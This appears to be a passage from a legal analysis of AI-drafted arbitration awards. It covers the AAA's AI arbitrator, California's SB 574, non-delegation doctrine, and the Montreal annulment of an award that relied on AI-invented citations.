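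In the American Arbitration Association's *Why AI Governance Matters Now*, an interview from June 2026, Reeves named an AI risk registry as a major priority. It will list the AAA's systems, assess their risks and record how the organisation made decisions about them. Such a record could show who approved a change to the AI arbitrator and on what evidence. The registry was apparently unfinished seven months after the AI arbitrator's launch. Reeves also cited an AAA survey in which only 22% of respondents were very confident that they could produce evidence of their AI governance decisions for a regulator or auditor. The AAA has not published an audit of its own. The chief executive who launched the system was due to step down on 2 October, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*.

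The AAAi Standards for AI in ADR (alternative dispute resolution) are principles for staff who design AI systems or choose suppliers. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Governance at the AAA* summarises them under headings such as privacy, accuracy and accountability. One principle is to "establish human ownership over AI" across the AAA's processes, and another calls for reliable outputs. The summary sets no acceptable error rate and does not require the AAA to withdraw a system that performs badly, so a party could not use these principles to show that the AI arbitrator had failed.

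Arbitrators have separate guidance on using AI tools, which the AAA presents as best practices for keeping their decisions fair, transparent and independent. The guidance is public, and each arbitrator has to apply it. The AI arbitration rules do not mention it, but they let the AAA disqualify an arbitrator who fails to act with diligence and good faith. The AAA could disqualify an arbitrator who had hardly read the file only if someone first discovered the failure.

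The AAA also trains the arbitrators who review the system's drafts. Its public descriptions omit the course's length and content, and whether an arbitrator can fail it. The training matters because, as Gorer notes, people tend to accept a machine's conclusions even when they contain errors.

### What the tests and release notes reveal

Before the launch, the AAA tested the system on completed cases. According to the UNCITRAL slides, its benchmark is "human parity", which means doing as well as human arbitrators. That is a fair standard given how many human errors go uncorrected, but it is hard to measure. If the system would have awarded $34,000 where the original arbitrator awarded $40,000, either could be wrong, or both could be reasonable. A good test would have several arbitrators decide the same case separately, then check whether the system differs from them more than they differ from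 one another. It would also use cases that were not in the training data. The AAA has not published enough detail about its method to show whether it did either.

Didia describes continuous scoring after launch, with alerts to the responsible team if performance declines, and the slides mention review "through human edits". The American Arbitration Association (AAA) should therefore be able to count how often arbitrators change a draft, and whether they correct punctuation or reverse the result. It has published no such figures and no error rate. In the platform's terms (*Digital Dispute Resolution Center™*, 2025), the AAA warns that the output may be incorrect, incomplete or biased and that it does not monitor the output in real time, so the parties and the arbitrator have to catch errors themselves during a case.

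The July release notes are more informative than the statements of principle. The AAA had fixed a fault that let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award before giving the required feedback on the key issues. Another fault had let the system use an unfinished analysis of an issue in the award. The system had also sometimes failed to retrieve supporting documents. The notes do not report whether any of this affected a real award, and with so few known cases it may not have.

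The case page could still wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement, and the analysis of key issues could still fail to appear. The AAA asks users who see these problems to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has all the relevant information. A party could report the first problem but not the second, which occurs on a screen that only the arbitrator sees. The AAA still deserves credit for publishing the list of faults, since human arbitrators do not publish lists of their own errors.

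### Decisions without an arbitrator

With Arbitrus.ai, Fortuna Arbitration's service, no human has to sign the decision. If Fortuna used its freedom to skip human review in the Buffalo case, no person on the deciding side would have read the email of 3 March. The subcontractor would lose a possible safeguard, but it would know whom to blame, because Fortuna could hardly say that an independent arbitrator should have caught the mistake.

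The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers the Resolution Simulator to a single party that wants to see how an arbitrator might analyse its dispute. The simulator apparently works without a human arbitrator. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the AAA stresses that the simulator is separate from the AI arbitrator and meant for planning and settlement. A bad simulation could lead a company to settle for too little, but the results do not bind anyone.

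The two products are less separate than that suggests, because the simulator uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator, according to Quinn Emanuel. A general contractor with dozens of similar disputes could try several versions of an argument in the simulator and file the one that did best, and the subcontractor might not know. Lawyers have always rehearsed their arguments, but they could not test them on a system so similar to the one that writes the draft award.

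### How much of the accountability stays human

The AAA says that if the AI "gets it wrong", the human arbitrator must find and correct any deficiency before issuing the award. It also says that humans remain responsible for the decision and accountable for it. The arbitrator can rewrite everything, so the claim has some substance, but many of the likely causes of a bad award are outside the arbitrator's control.

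The AAA chose the model and the training data with its developer. It controls the prompts that tell the model how to analyse a case, and it designed the screens where the arbitrator reads that analysis. If a badly written prompt led the system to misread a common payment clause in 50 cases, each of the 50 arbitrators would have to spot the error separately, while the AAA could correct it for all of them at once.

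The AAA decides who is on the roster, uses software to select from it, and sets the fee. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's charges and the arbitrator's pay, but the rules do not specify the split. Even if the arbitrator received the full amount, it would cover just over six hours of work at a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour. That may be enough for a small case file, but an arbitrator who started again from the documents in a large one would be working partly for free, and would still have to finish within five business days unless the AAA granted more time.

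The AAA also controls much of the evidence. Under the rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify in a related court case. The terms of use forbid them to probe or reverse engineer the system. A party can request copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are privileged or confidential, and could perhaps withhold the draft award on that ground. A subcontractor who suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it would have trouble proving it.

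The slides for UNCITRAL promise "institutional accountability throughout the lifecycle", which describes who has control more accurately than the AAA's assurance to its customers. But the AI rules and platform terms give parties no way to use that promise. The subcontractor has no right under them to an explanation of the model, the prompts or the choice of arbitrator, and they exclude compensation even if one of these caused the error.

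## May an arbitrator leave the decision to AI?

An arbitrator may get help with a case but must decide it personally. This non-delegation rule is much older than AI, and hardly anyone in arbitration disputes it. People do disagree about where help ends and deciding begins, especially when an AI system has drafted the whole award and the arbitrator only has to sign it. A California statute applies the rule to generative AI from 1 January 2027, but its final wording doesn't settle that disagreement.

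### Why the decision is personal

The rule follows from the source of an arbitrator's power. The state gives a judge the power to rule on the Buffalo invoice, and a colleague can take over if the judge falls ill. An arbitrator has that power only because the two companies agreed to accept that person's judgment, or let an institution choose the person for them. They may have wanted someone who had spent 20 years on building sites. If the arbitrator quietly passes the file to a junior colleague, the companies get a decision from a stranger whose conflicts of interest they had no chance to check. English law treats an arbitrator's authority as personal, so it ends on death.

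Arbitrators can still ask for advice. The English Arbitration Act lets them appoint experts and legal advisers, provided the parties have a chance to comment on the advice. But an adviser can end up making the decision. In *Sacheri v. Robotto* (1989), arbitrators who were not lawyers felt unable to decide the legal questions and had a lawyer draft the award. Italy's highest civil court held that they had delegated a task that was theirs alone.

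### The older dispute over tribunal secretaries

Arbitrators in large cases often have a secretary, usually a younger lawyer, who organises the file and may also draft parts of the award. Few people object if the secretary writes up the dates and the parties' arguments, but more object if the secretary writes the reasons for the decision.

The best-known dispute over arbitrators delegating their work concerned the Russian oil company Yukos. In 2014 three arbitrators ordered Russia to pay the company's former shareholders about $50 billion. Russia pointed out that the arbitrators' assistant had billed more hours than any of them, and a linguist it hired concluded that the assistant had probably written most of the main chapters of the awards. In 2020 a Dutch appeal court refused to annul the awards on that ground. The court reasoned that even if the assistant had drafted large parts, the arbitrators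 had adopted the text and taken responsibility for it. The Dutch Supreme Court left that conclusion in place the following year.

An English judge took a similar view in *P v Q* (2017), where a presiding arbitrator had misaddressed an email asking the secretary for a reaction to one party's latest letter. The judge thought it better practice not to ask a secretary for views on the merits, but saw no breach as long as the arbitrator made an independent decision.

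These rulings support the case for human sign-off, because if arbitrators may adopt an assistant's draft, it is hard to see why they may not adopt a machine's. But the comparison has limits. A secretary should start drafting after the arbitrators have discussed the case, whereas the American Arbitration Association's system analyses each issue first and then prompts the arbitrator for feedback. An arbitrator can also ask a secretary why the draft ignores a particular email and get an honest account of what the secretary read. An AI system will also produce an answer, but that answer may not describe how the system reached its draft.

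### Laws that require a human being

Some countries avoid part of the problem by limiting who can be an arbitrator. Under article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, only a natural person (a human being) with full civil rights can act as one. If the arbitration clause names a company or institution, that body can only organise the arbitration. The article covers domestic cases, and France's separate rules for international arbitration do not include it. Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese law also reserve the role for natural persons.

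A fully automated award would fail this test in a French domestic case. An award under human sign-off would pass, because a person holds the office and signs the award, however much of the work that person did. The Model Law and the US Federal Arbitration Act do not expressly require a human arbitrator, although their drafters clearly had people in mind.

### Two professional guidelines

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a non-profit organisation that promotes arbitration of technology disputes, published guidelines in April 2024. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, published its own in 2025. Both sets of guidelines forbid delegation to AI but define it differently.

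According to Freshfields' *AI and arbitration*, the SVAMC's Guideline 6 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their personal mandate" to an AI tool, above all their decision-making. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that under Ciarb's guideline, arbitrators should not give up their decision-making powers, and they remain responsible for every aspect of the award. Ciarb also wants them to avoid delegating tasks where AI could influence a decision. It probably does not mean to rule out an AI summary of the evidence, though a literal reading would. Its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) treats searching the case file for evidence as far less risky than having a tool decide a disputed issue.

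Ciarb expects arbitrators to check independently that AI output is accurate, according to Baker McKenzie. The SVAMC says that if a tool cannot cite a source that others can check, the arbitrator must not assume that one exists. Neither rule does much about an omission, such as the email of 3 March, but Ciarb also warns that arbitrators have to consider all the exhibits, not "a limited selection determined by an AI Tool".

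The SVAMC and Ciarb guidelines differ most on disclosure. According to *SVAMC Issues Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration*, the SVAMC considered requiring disclosure whenever AI could materially affect the outcome but chose to have it assessed case by case. Ciarb recommends that arbitrators discuss their AI tools with the parties at the start and not use them if the parties disagree. Either party can therefore veto the arbitrator's use of AI under Ciarb's guideline, while the SVAMC's sometimes lets the arbitrator use AI without telling the parties.

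Arbitral institutions have mostly taken positions somewhere between the two. The Stockholm-based SCC Arbitration Institute's *SCC Guide to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) encourages arbitrators to disclose any use of AI to research or interpret the facts and the law, partly so that they do not exceed their mandate. The Vienna centre's note of April 2025 also rules out delegation but leaves disclosure to the arbitrators' discretion, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026). The strictest rule is in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLM) in Arbitration*, from Arbitration Forums, an American provider that handles disputes between insurers. It forbids arbitrators to let AI "generate or influence" a decision, or even to upload case information to an AI platform. The American Arbitration Association starts from the same principle but does the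 opposite, selling a service built around an AI draft.

### How a guideline becomes binding

Neither professional guideline binds anyone by itself. Linklaters' *Charting the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) calls Ciarb's guideline "soft law", meaning advice that people tend to follow without a legal duty to. The parties can make it binding by writing it into their arbitration clause or agreeing to it once a dispute has begun. The arbitrator can also adopt it in a procedural order, a written direction on how to run the case. Ciarb supplies a template for each route.

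Whether the rules on AI are set by a procedural order or by an agreement between the parties affects who can enforce them. If a party breaks a procedural order on AI, the arbitrator can make that party pay more of the costs or draw conclusions against it. If the arbitrator breaks the order, nobody else in the arbitration has the same power. An agreement gives the parties a better chance of a remedy, because many courts can annul an award if the procedure departed from what the parties agreed.

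Under Ciarb's guideline, using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility unless the arbitrator and the parties "expressly agree to the contrary in writing". An arbitrator worried about using an AI draft could therefore ask the parties at the outset to agree to reduce the arbitrator's responsibility, subject to any law that forbids it. A small company might find it awkward to refuse the person who will decide its case.

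### What California enacted

California's governor signed Senate Bill 574 (chapter 858 of the 2026 statutes) on 30 September 2026. The act adds section 1282.1 to the state's Code of Civil Procedure. The section takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the general rule, because the act has no urgency clause and sets no operative date. The act has no provision for cases already under way, such as one where the AI drafts the award in December and the arbitrator signs it in January.

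Under the section, an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool, or rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. If the arbitrator in the Buffalo case sat in Los Angeles and asked a chatbot what it usually costs to repair failed wiring, the arbitrator would have to tell both companies about the answer before using it. A chronology that AI compiled from the parties' own emails would probably not count as outside the record, so the arbitrator could use it without telling them.

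Earlier versions of the bill went further, as the marked-up texts on CalMatters show. Much of the wording closely matches the two professional guidelines, although the legislative analyses name only a judicial standard and a court ruling as models. On 13 August 2026, less than three weeks before the final vote, amendments removed four of the arbitrator rules.

| Rule for arbitrators | Similar wording | In the final law? |
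|---|---|---|
| Do not delegate any part of decision-making to generative AI | SVAMC | Yes |
| Do not let AI replace your own analysis of the facts, law and evidence | SVAMC | No |
| Do not relinquish decision-making powers, and avoid delegating tasks if this could influence decisions | Ciarb | No |
| Disclose AI information from outside the record before relying on it | SVAMC | Yes |
| Do not assume that sources exist if nobody can verify them | SVAMC | No |
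| Take responsibility for all aspects of the award | Ciarb | No |
| AI use does not remove the duties of neutrality, competence and diligence | None | Yes, added in August |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) described the list in July as a set of "synonyms for 'delegate'" that mostly fell under one basic principle. That description fits the rules on independent analysis and relinquished powers, and cutting them may have only removed repetition. It doesn't fit the responsibility clause, since an arbitrator can be responsible for an award without delegating anything. The clause would have stopped an arbitrator from blaming the tool for a mistake. Without it, a party has to argue that the arbitrator lacked competence or diligence, and the section provides no penalty even if the party is right.

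Senator Tom Umberg, the bill's author, had presented responsibility as the purpose of the whole measure. "We need to have a human who is responsible for whatever product is produced," he told a committee on 30 June, adding that the bill did this, according to Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026). Six weeks later, the bill no longer contained the sentence that most directly assigned that responsibility to arbitrators.

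Many descriptions of the law are out of date, so readers should check the final text. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* says that arbitrators must take full responsibility for the award, which was correct while the bill was pending. GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site, makes the same claim in a summary marked as verified on 2 October, directly above the final text, which lacks the clause. Even the Senate's last analysis lists the deleted rule against delegating tasks that could influence a decision.

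### Is a drafted award a delegated decision?

The words "any part" and "process" favour a strict reading. Deciding the Buffalo dispute involves identifying the issues, weighing the inspection report against the emails, and settling on a sum. In the American Arbitration Association's workflow, the AI system does each of these first. The association's rules call the result a "preliminary decision", so it is awkward to argue that no part of the deciding has gone to the machine. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* concluded that the bill, as it then stood, would keep the system out of cases based in California. By July, the association's platform already excluded binding arbitration in the state, apparently as a precaution, though the association may have had other reasons.

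The opposing argument is that delegating a decision means giving someone else the power to make it. A draft has no legal effect until the arbitrator adopts it, and the arbitrator can reject it. The Dutch courts accepted this reasoning in the Yukos case, which involved a human assistant. Umberg also described the aim as having a human "make ultimate decisions", which human sign-off arguably achieves. A strict reading is also hard to limit. If every step that shapes the result is part of the process, an arbitrator could not ask AI for a chronology, and nothing suggests that the legislature wanted to ban that.

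The August deletions can support either side. California courts sometimes infer that a law does not contain a rule which the legislature struck from the bill. On that approach, arbitrators may now give AI tasks that could influence a decision, including drafting an award. But if the deleted rules were only synonyms, as the Assembly committee thought, the remaining sentence already covers them and the deletions changed nothing. An Assembly analysis in the CalMatters record, written after the amendments, still gives the bill's aim as ensuring that arbitration providers do not use AI "to make the actual judgment".

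I find the strict reading more convincing when a system proposes an outcome before the arbitrator has formed a view, because the statute protects the process as well as the result. The strict reading is weaker when the arbitrator decides first and asks AI to write up the reasons. ADR Chambers has announced a service in Canada in which the system reaches a decision and a human confirms the reasoning. That service would be harder to defend under such a law than the American Arbitration Association's. No court has ruled on the section of the statute. An earlier California lawsuit over an arbitrator's alleged use of ChatGPT might have clarified the general rule, but Bloomberg Government reports that the federal court dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction.

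The definition of generative AI covers any system that "can generate" synthetic content such as text, whatever the arbitrator uses it for. According to an Assembly analysis, this probably includes AI features in ordinary legal research platforms. But the definition might not cover a program that only calculates a likely award from past cases and produces a number without any text. An arbitrator who adopted that number without thinking would still break the general non-delegation rule, though perhaps not section 1282.1.

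### Objections and support

The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. In a letter to the legislature, it described its own AI standards and its guidance for arbitrators, and warned that safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation" unless lawmakers calibrated them carefully. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, the association also considered the AI provisions unclear and wanted protection from liability when an arbitrator uses AI. It separately objected that the bill's new complaints procedure would weaken the confidentiality of mediation.

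The complaint about clarity has merit, since a provider cannot tell from the final text whether human sign-off is legal. The request for protection from liability is harder to reconcile with the association's assurance to customers that humans remain accountable for its AI awards. The final law grants no such protection, but it also lacks the responsibility clause. The legislative record does not show whether the association's lobbying contributed to the clause's deletion, and the association was still listed as an opponent two weeks later.

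Supporters included a large union, SEIU California, and two advocacy groups, TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy. Oakland Privacy called the bill "modest baseline standards" for a problem that was growing more frequent. Much of the evidence before the legislature concerned lawyers rather than arbitrators. The Assembly privacy committee cited a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It also noted that AI searches can miss important information even when people check the results, which is closer to the danger in arbitration. Nobody produced an example of an AI-drafted award that had gone wrong, which is unsurprising because the official systems had issued few or none. The bill passed its final votes 75–0 and 39–0.

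### Does federal law override the ban?

Federal law prevails over state law in the United States, and the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. A state can apply its ordinary contract rules, such as those against fraud, but it cannot single out arbitration for worse treatment. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court used the act to strike down a California rule that had protected consumers' ability to bring group claims. The Court said a state may not interfere with "fundamental attributes of arbitration".

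David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration could fail for this reason, unless the Supreme Court held that federal law itself prohibits automation. The argument is easy to apply to human sign-off. If two companies choose an AI process because it is fast and cheap, and a state then forbids their arbitrator to take part, they no longer get the arbitration they agreed to. Section 1282.1 also treats arbitrators more strictly than California treats its judges.

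California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) argued in January that the bill should not conflict with the federal act because it was a guideline on using AI in arbitration and did not affect "the arbitration of claims". But the bill does affect the claims of two companies that want the AI process. A better reply is that they can still arbitrate, with an arbitrator who works without the AI draft, and that their agreement to arbitrate remains enforceable. States have long regulated arbitrators' ethics and disclosures. The Supreme Court also held in *Volt v. Stanford* (1989) that parties who choose a state's arbitration law can be held to its procedural rules, so section 1282.1 might apply when a contract adopts California's arbitration act.

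The strength of the federal objection depends on how much the section bans. If it only requires a human to make the final decision, it preserves what most people would call a basic feature of arbitration, and a federal challenge would probably struggle. If it bans any AI draft, it removes a product that both sides may have wanted, and the challenge becomes much more serious. A court that wanted to save the section could therefore read it narrowly, allowing AI drafts as long as a human makes the final decision.

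### Can the parties agree to have no human at all?

The usual reason for the non-delegation rule is that the parties trusted a particular person to decide. That reason disappears if they knowingly choose a machine. The law professor Amy Schmitz doubts that a court would enforce an award no human had signed, but she also sees the case for enforcing it. She told Bloomberg Government that the federal act basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. Those terms would include two companies' agreement to let software decide their dispute.

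An opponent can answer that the act enforces agreements to arbitrate, and that a decision by software may not be arbitration. The act doesn't clearly define arbitration. Supreme Court rulings describe it as a process based on a written contract and consent, before a neutral third party. Software could be neutral in that it has no stake in the invoice, but it is less obviously a "party" of any kind. The act's grounds for annulment also presuppose someone who can be corrupt or misbehave. A court could apply them to the company that runs the system, but only by stretching their wording.

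Section 1282.1 fits badly when the software itself is the arbitrator, because it regulates what "an arbitrator" delegates. The software would have delegated nothing, so a judge who read the section very literally might find no breach, even though the law is meant to keep humans in charge. According to an Assembly analysis, the bill's complaints procedure would cover all arbitrators, "human and computer".

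If the section does apply, the parties might try to waive it, which the section neither allows nor forbids. Under California's Civil Code, people can give up the benefit of a law that exists solely for them, but a private agreement cannot override a law "established for a public reason". Two companies with lawyers could argue that the rule protects only the parties. The state could reply that a court may have to enforce the award, so the public has an interest in whether a human made it. Horton could imagine states taking a middle course and allowing full automation only under rules on fairness or transparency.

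A less risky option for companies that want a machine's answer is to agree by contract, without calling it arbitration, to pay whatever sum the software calculates, much as businesses agree to accept a valuer's price for shares. If the Cleveland contractor then refused to pay, the subcontractor would sue for breach of contract. It would lose the quick route from award to judgment and could not use the New York Convention to reach the money in Toronto, but it would not have to persuade a court that software can be an arbitrator.

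This assumes that both sides know what they are agreeing to. Under Fortuna Arbitration's rules, the company decides whether a human reviews a ruling, so a party that signs up has not clearly chosen either a machine or a person. A consumer who accepted those rules with a tap on a phone could argue even more strongly that they made no such choice.

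## When will a court annul an award that AI helped to write?

On 22 April 2026, a judge in Montreal annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist. This was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. The arbitrator's conclusion was probably defensible. If he had checked his citations, the award would almost certainly have survived, however much of the thinking he had left to AI.

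### The Montreal case

Centre de Santé Osman offers residential care to adults under contract with Quebec's public health service. It signed two contracts in August 2019, but its first resident arrived in July 2022. Osman claimed about C$1.2 million for the period in between, when it had places available and received nothing. The contracts incorporated a national agreement that ARIHQ, an association of such homes, had negotiated with the health ministry. The agreement required homes to give written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The health service gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021, and ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024.

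The parties chose Michel Jeanniot from an agreed list of ten arbitrators. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because it was filed too late, without considering whether the health service owed Osman any money. In early November, a few days before the three-month limit expired, ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award.

In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan checked each citation in arbitrator Jeanniot's award. Nobody could find an article that Jeanniot had attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. Three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that an arbitral award about a 30-day deadline did not exist. A labour tribunal ruling with a similar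 number was real, but its 30-day deadline came from a statute, not a contract. The article, the three decisions and the supposed arbitral award were the only authorities Jeanniot cited for his own reasoning. His other citations appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments.

ARIHQ and Osman first argued that the award violated public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code does not let a contract change the time limit for suing, which is three years for a breach of contract. Sheehan rejected the argument because a Quebec court cannot annul an award for an error of law, even an error about a rule of public policy, unless the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles. He also doubted that the outcome was wrong. In a decision that Jeanniot could have cited, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract, reasoning that the right to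 sue arises only once notice has been given.

The second argument succeeded. A Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure. The health service pointed out that the Code of Civil Procedure does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that person. He treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it, and an arbitrator who receives the reasons ready-made loses that chance.

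Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result. The health service objected that nobody had called an expert to prove the use of AI, but the standard of proof was only the balance of probabilities, and the judge found that the false references met it. He considered the breach serious because the invented authorities were central to the award, and a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have led Jeanniot to reconsider.

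The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Osman has won a second hearing but no money, and the new arbitrator could also dismiss the claim as late. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* and the commentaries by Mayer Brown and Gowling WLG do not mention an appeal, but they may have been published too early to report one.

### How far the ruling goes

Arbitrators can still use researchers, clerks and translators, and Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with their using a reliable AI tool. He also said that some awards with false references should be upheld, for example if the arbitrator made little use of AI or used it on a minor issue. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award.

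He did not decide what would happen on appeal, where a court that can correct errors might uphold a sound decision despite the arbitrator's breach. The health service also relied on *Haghshenas*, the Canadian immigration ruling, but Sheehan noted that the evidence in that case showed that an official, not the software, had made the decision.

The ruling is weakest where it infers delegation from false citations. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked them. On that account, he was careless but did decide the case. The judgment contains no explanation from him, so Sheehan had to infer what happened from the text of the award.

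Adams and Reese, an American law firm, suggests that an arbitrator who uses AI only for drafting, after reaching findings, may be in a stronger position even if the award contains errors. Jeanniot would say that he did roughly this.

It is also unclear whether the breach changed the result. Sheehan found that it probably had a significant effect, but he had just cited a real appellate decision that supported a similar clause. His finding is easier to defend if a proper search could have changed Jeanniot's mind. Jeanniot had called the deadline a forfeiture clause, which Sheehan thought was legally wrong, and another arbitrator had reached a different result in a dispute over the same issue. A careful search would probably have changed the reasoning, but perhaps not the outcome.

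### An American challenge that ended early

A year before the Montreal ruling, an American court was asked to consider an arbitrator's alleged use of AI, but it never ruled on the issue. John LaPaglia, a customer of the PC game store Steam, had brought an antitrust claim against its owner, Valve, in an American Arbitration Association (AAA) arbitration and lost. On 8 April 2025, he asked a federal court in San Diego to annul the award. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), he accused the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, of improperly relying on AI.

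LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. Saydah issued a 29-page award on 7 January 2025, 15 days after the final brief and just before a trip to the Galápagos Islands. LaPaglia said that Saydah had told the parties he wanted to decide quickly because of the trip, and had mentioned using AI to write articles. The award also allegedly contained false information that neither side had presented, including an unsourced passage about the gaming platform Roblox.

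LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the public parts of the award, and ChatGPT answered that an AI probably had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) criticised the claim partly for relying on that answer. The criticism is fair, because a chatbot normally has no access to what it wrote for other people and can only guess from the style, and legal writing is formulaic. The alleged errors of fact were much better evidence, because the court could have compared them with the transcript. But they would not have shown whether a machine or a person made the mistakes.

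LaPaglia also made a more conventional complaint. He said that Saydah had combined his claim with those of 22 other people, although the contract allowed this only if everyone agreed. A judge could have tested that complaint by reading the contract, without knowing how Saydah wrote the award.

Simson (2025), in *Judge Won't Nix Alleged AI-Tainted Award In Gaming Fight*, reported that the court dismissed the case on 9 December 2025 "on technical grounds". Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), a federal judge deciding whether to annul an award usually has to find jurisdiction in the annulment request itself and cannot rely on the original claim, even if that claim involves federal law, as LaPaglia's antitrust claim did. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that this rule defeated LaPaglia's petition. The sum in dispute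 was also below the $75,000 threshold.

LaPaglia could have gone to a state court instead, but by December the normal deadline for a new challenge had long passed, and he would have needed a judge to excuse the delay. A consumer with a small claim will usually face the same jurisdictional obstacle in federal court, so state courts may be the first in the United States to rule on the use of AI in an award.

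### The Montreal facts under other laws

Suppose that Osman's dispute had arisen elsewhere, with the same invented citations and no other evidence of AI use.

| Law | Most promising ground | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Arbitration Act | The arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties gave | The award survives without better evidence of delegation |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | The procedure departed from the parties' agreement | Annulment, if the judge accepts Sheehan's inference |
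| English Arbitration Act | Serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice | The challenge fails as late, and is uncertain even if on time |

The Montreal ruling would be most persuasive in Model Law countries. Quebec drew heavily on the Model Law when it reformed its arbitration rules in 1986, and Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the ground Sheehan used closely matches one in article 34. Courts in these countries generally ask whether the procedural error was serious, although the drafting history suggests they may annul an award even for a minor one. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, points out that the New York Convention contains a similar ground for refusing to enforce a foreign award. A company could therefore raise the invented citations in the country where its money is, even if nobody had challenged the award at the seat.

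Osman might also have argued in a Model Law court that it had no chance to respond to the invented authorities, since they first appeared in the award. In Montreal, it also raised a complaint about its right to be heard, but withdrew it at the hearing.

A Singapore case suggests that judges in a Model Law country can annul an award over borrowed reasoning. In *DJO v. DJP* (2025), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an award about a railway project in India. The arbitrators had taken at least 212 of its 451 paragraphs from awards in two related cases, and had kept references to arguments that nobody had made in this one. AI played no part. The losing party could prove the copying because the judges could compare the award with the earlier ones, but a new AI draft has no such original to compare it with.

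An American judge would probably be less receptive. Five invented authorities are good evidence of poor research, but under *Oxford Health* a poor decision stands if the arbitrator was at least interpreting the contract. The doctrine about arbitrators who deliberately ignore the law wouldn't help the challenger either, because Jeanniot seems to have believed his authorities were real. American arbitrators often don't have to give reasons unless the parties ask for them, so it would be odd to annul an award over false citations if the same award would have been valid with no citations.

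The result could change if a party proved that AI had made the decision. In *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), a federal appeals court annulled an award because the panel's chair had falsely claimed to be a lawyer. The losing company had picked him partly for his supposed legal experience and did not have to prove that a real lawyer would have ruled differently. A party that did not get the decision-maker it had chosen could rely on that case. Evans concludes that, under the current Federal Arbitration Act, courts cannot enforce an award made without any human involvement. That conclusion would not settle Osman's case, because a human arbitrator held a hearing and signed the award.

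In England, Osman would have missed the deadline, which is normally 28 days after the award, because it applied after about 90. If a judge excused the delay, Osman could argue that the arbitrator had acted unfairly by relying on authorities that neither side had seen. Mayer Brown compares this with *P v. D* (2019), in which an English judge set aside an award that rested on a point nobody had put to the relevant witness.

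Osman would also have to show that Jeanniot might well have reached a different conclusion without the invented cases. The health service would reply that a real appellate decision supported the same outcome. Sheehan considered a similar question and found for Osman, but English judges rarely intervene, and one could easily disagree. If the contract allowed appeals on points of law, the judge could decide whether the 90-day clause was valid, and Osman might lose on the law despite the fake citations.

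Under English law, an award is even harder to challenge if the invented case came from the other side's lawyer. A party that takes part in an arbitration without objecting can lose the right to complain later, unless it could not have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence. Mayer Brown warns that a judge might hold the losing party responsible for missing a fake citation, because checking one takes only minutes. A large law firm can check every citation its opponent submits, but a small electrical company without a lawyer may not know that it should, and could lose its only ground for annulment.

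According to Wolters Kluwer's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?*, no court appears to have directly addressed whether an AI-assisted award is enforceable. More challenges to awards are likely, and experts in Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) link the increase to AI. Some of these challenges may be opportunistic rather than based on a real grievance.

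### Why AI use is hard to prove

Sheehan had unusually good evidence, because anyone with access to a legal database could check the references, and every one of them failed. The Buffalo subcontractor would have nothing comparable. Its arbitrator might paste the case file into a chatbot, get back a clear award that cites the right clause and two genuine cases but overlooks the email of 3 March, and sign it after checking the cases. That award would look the same as one written by a careful person who had missed the email.

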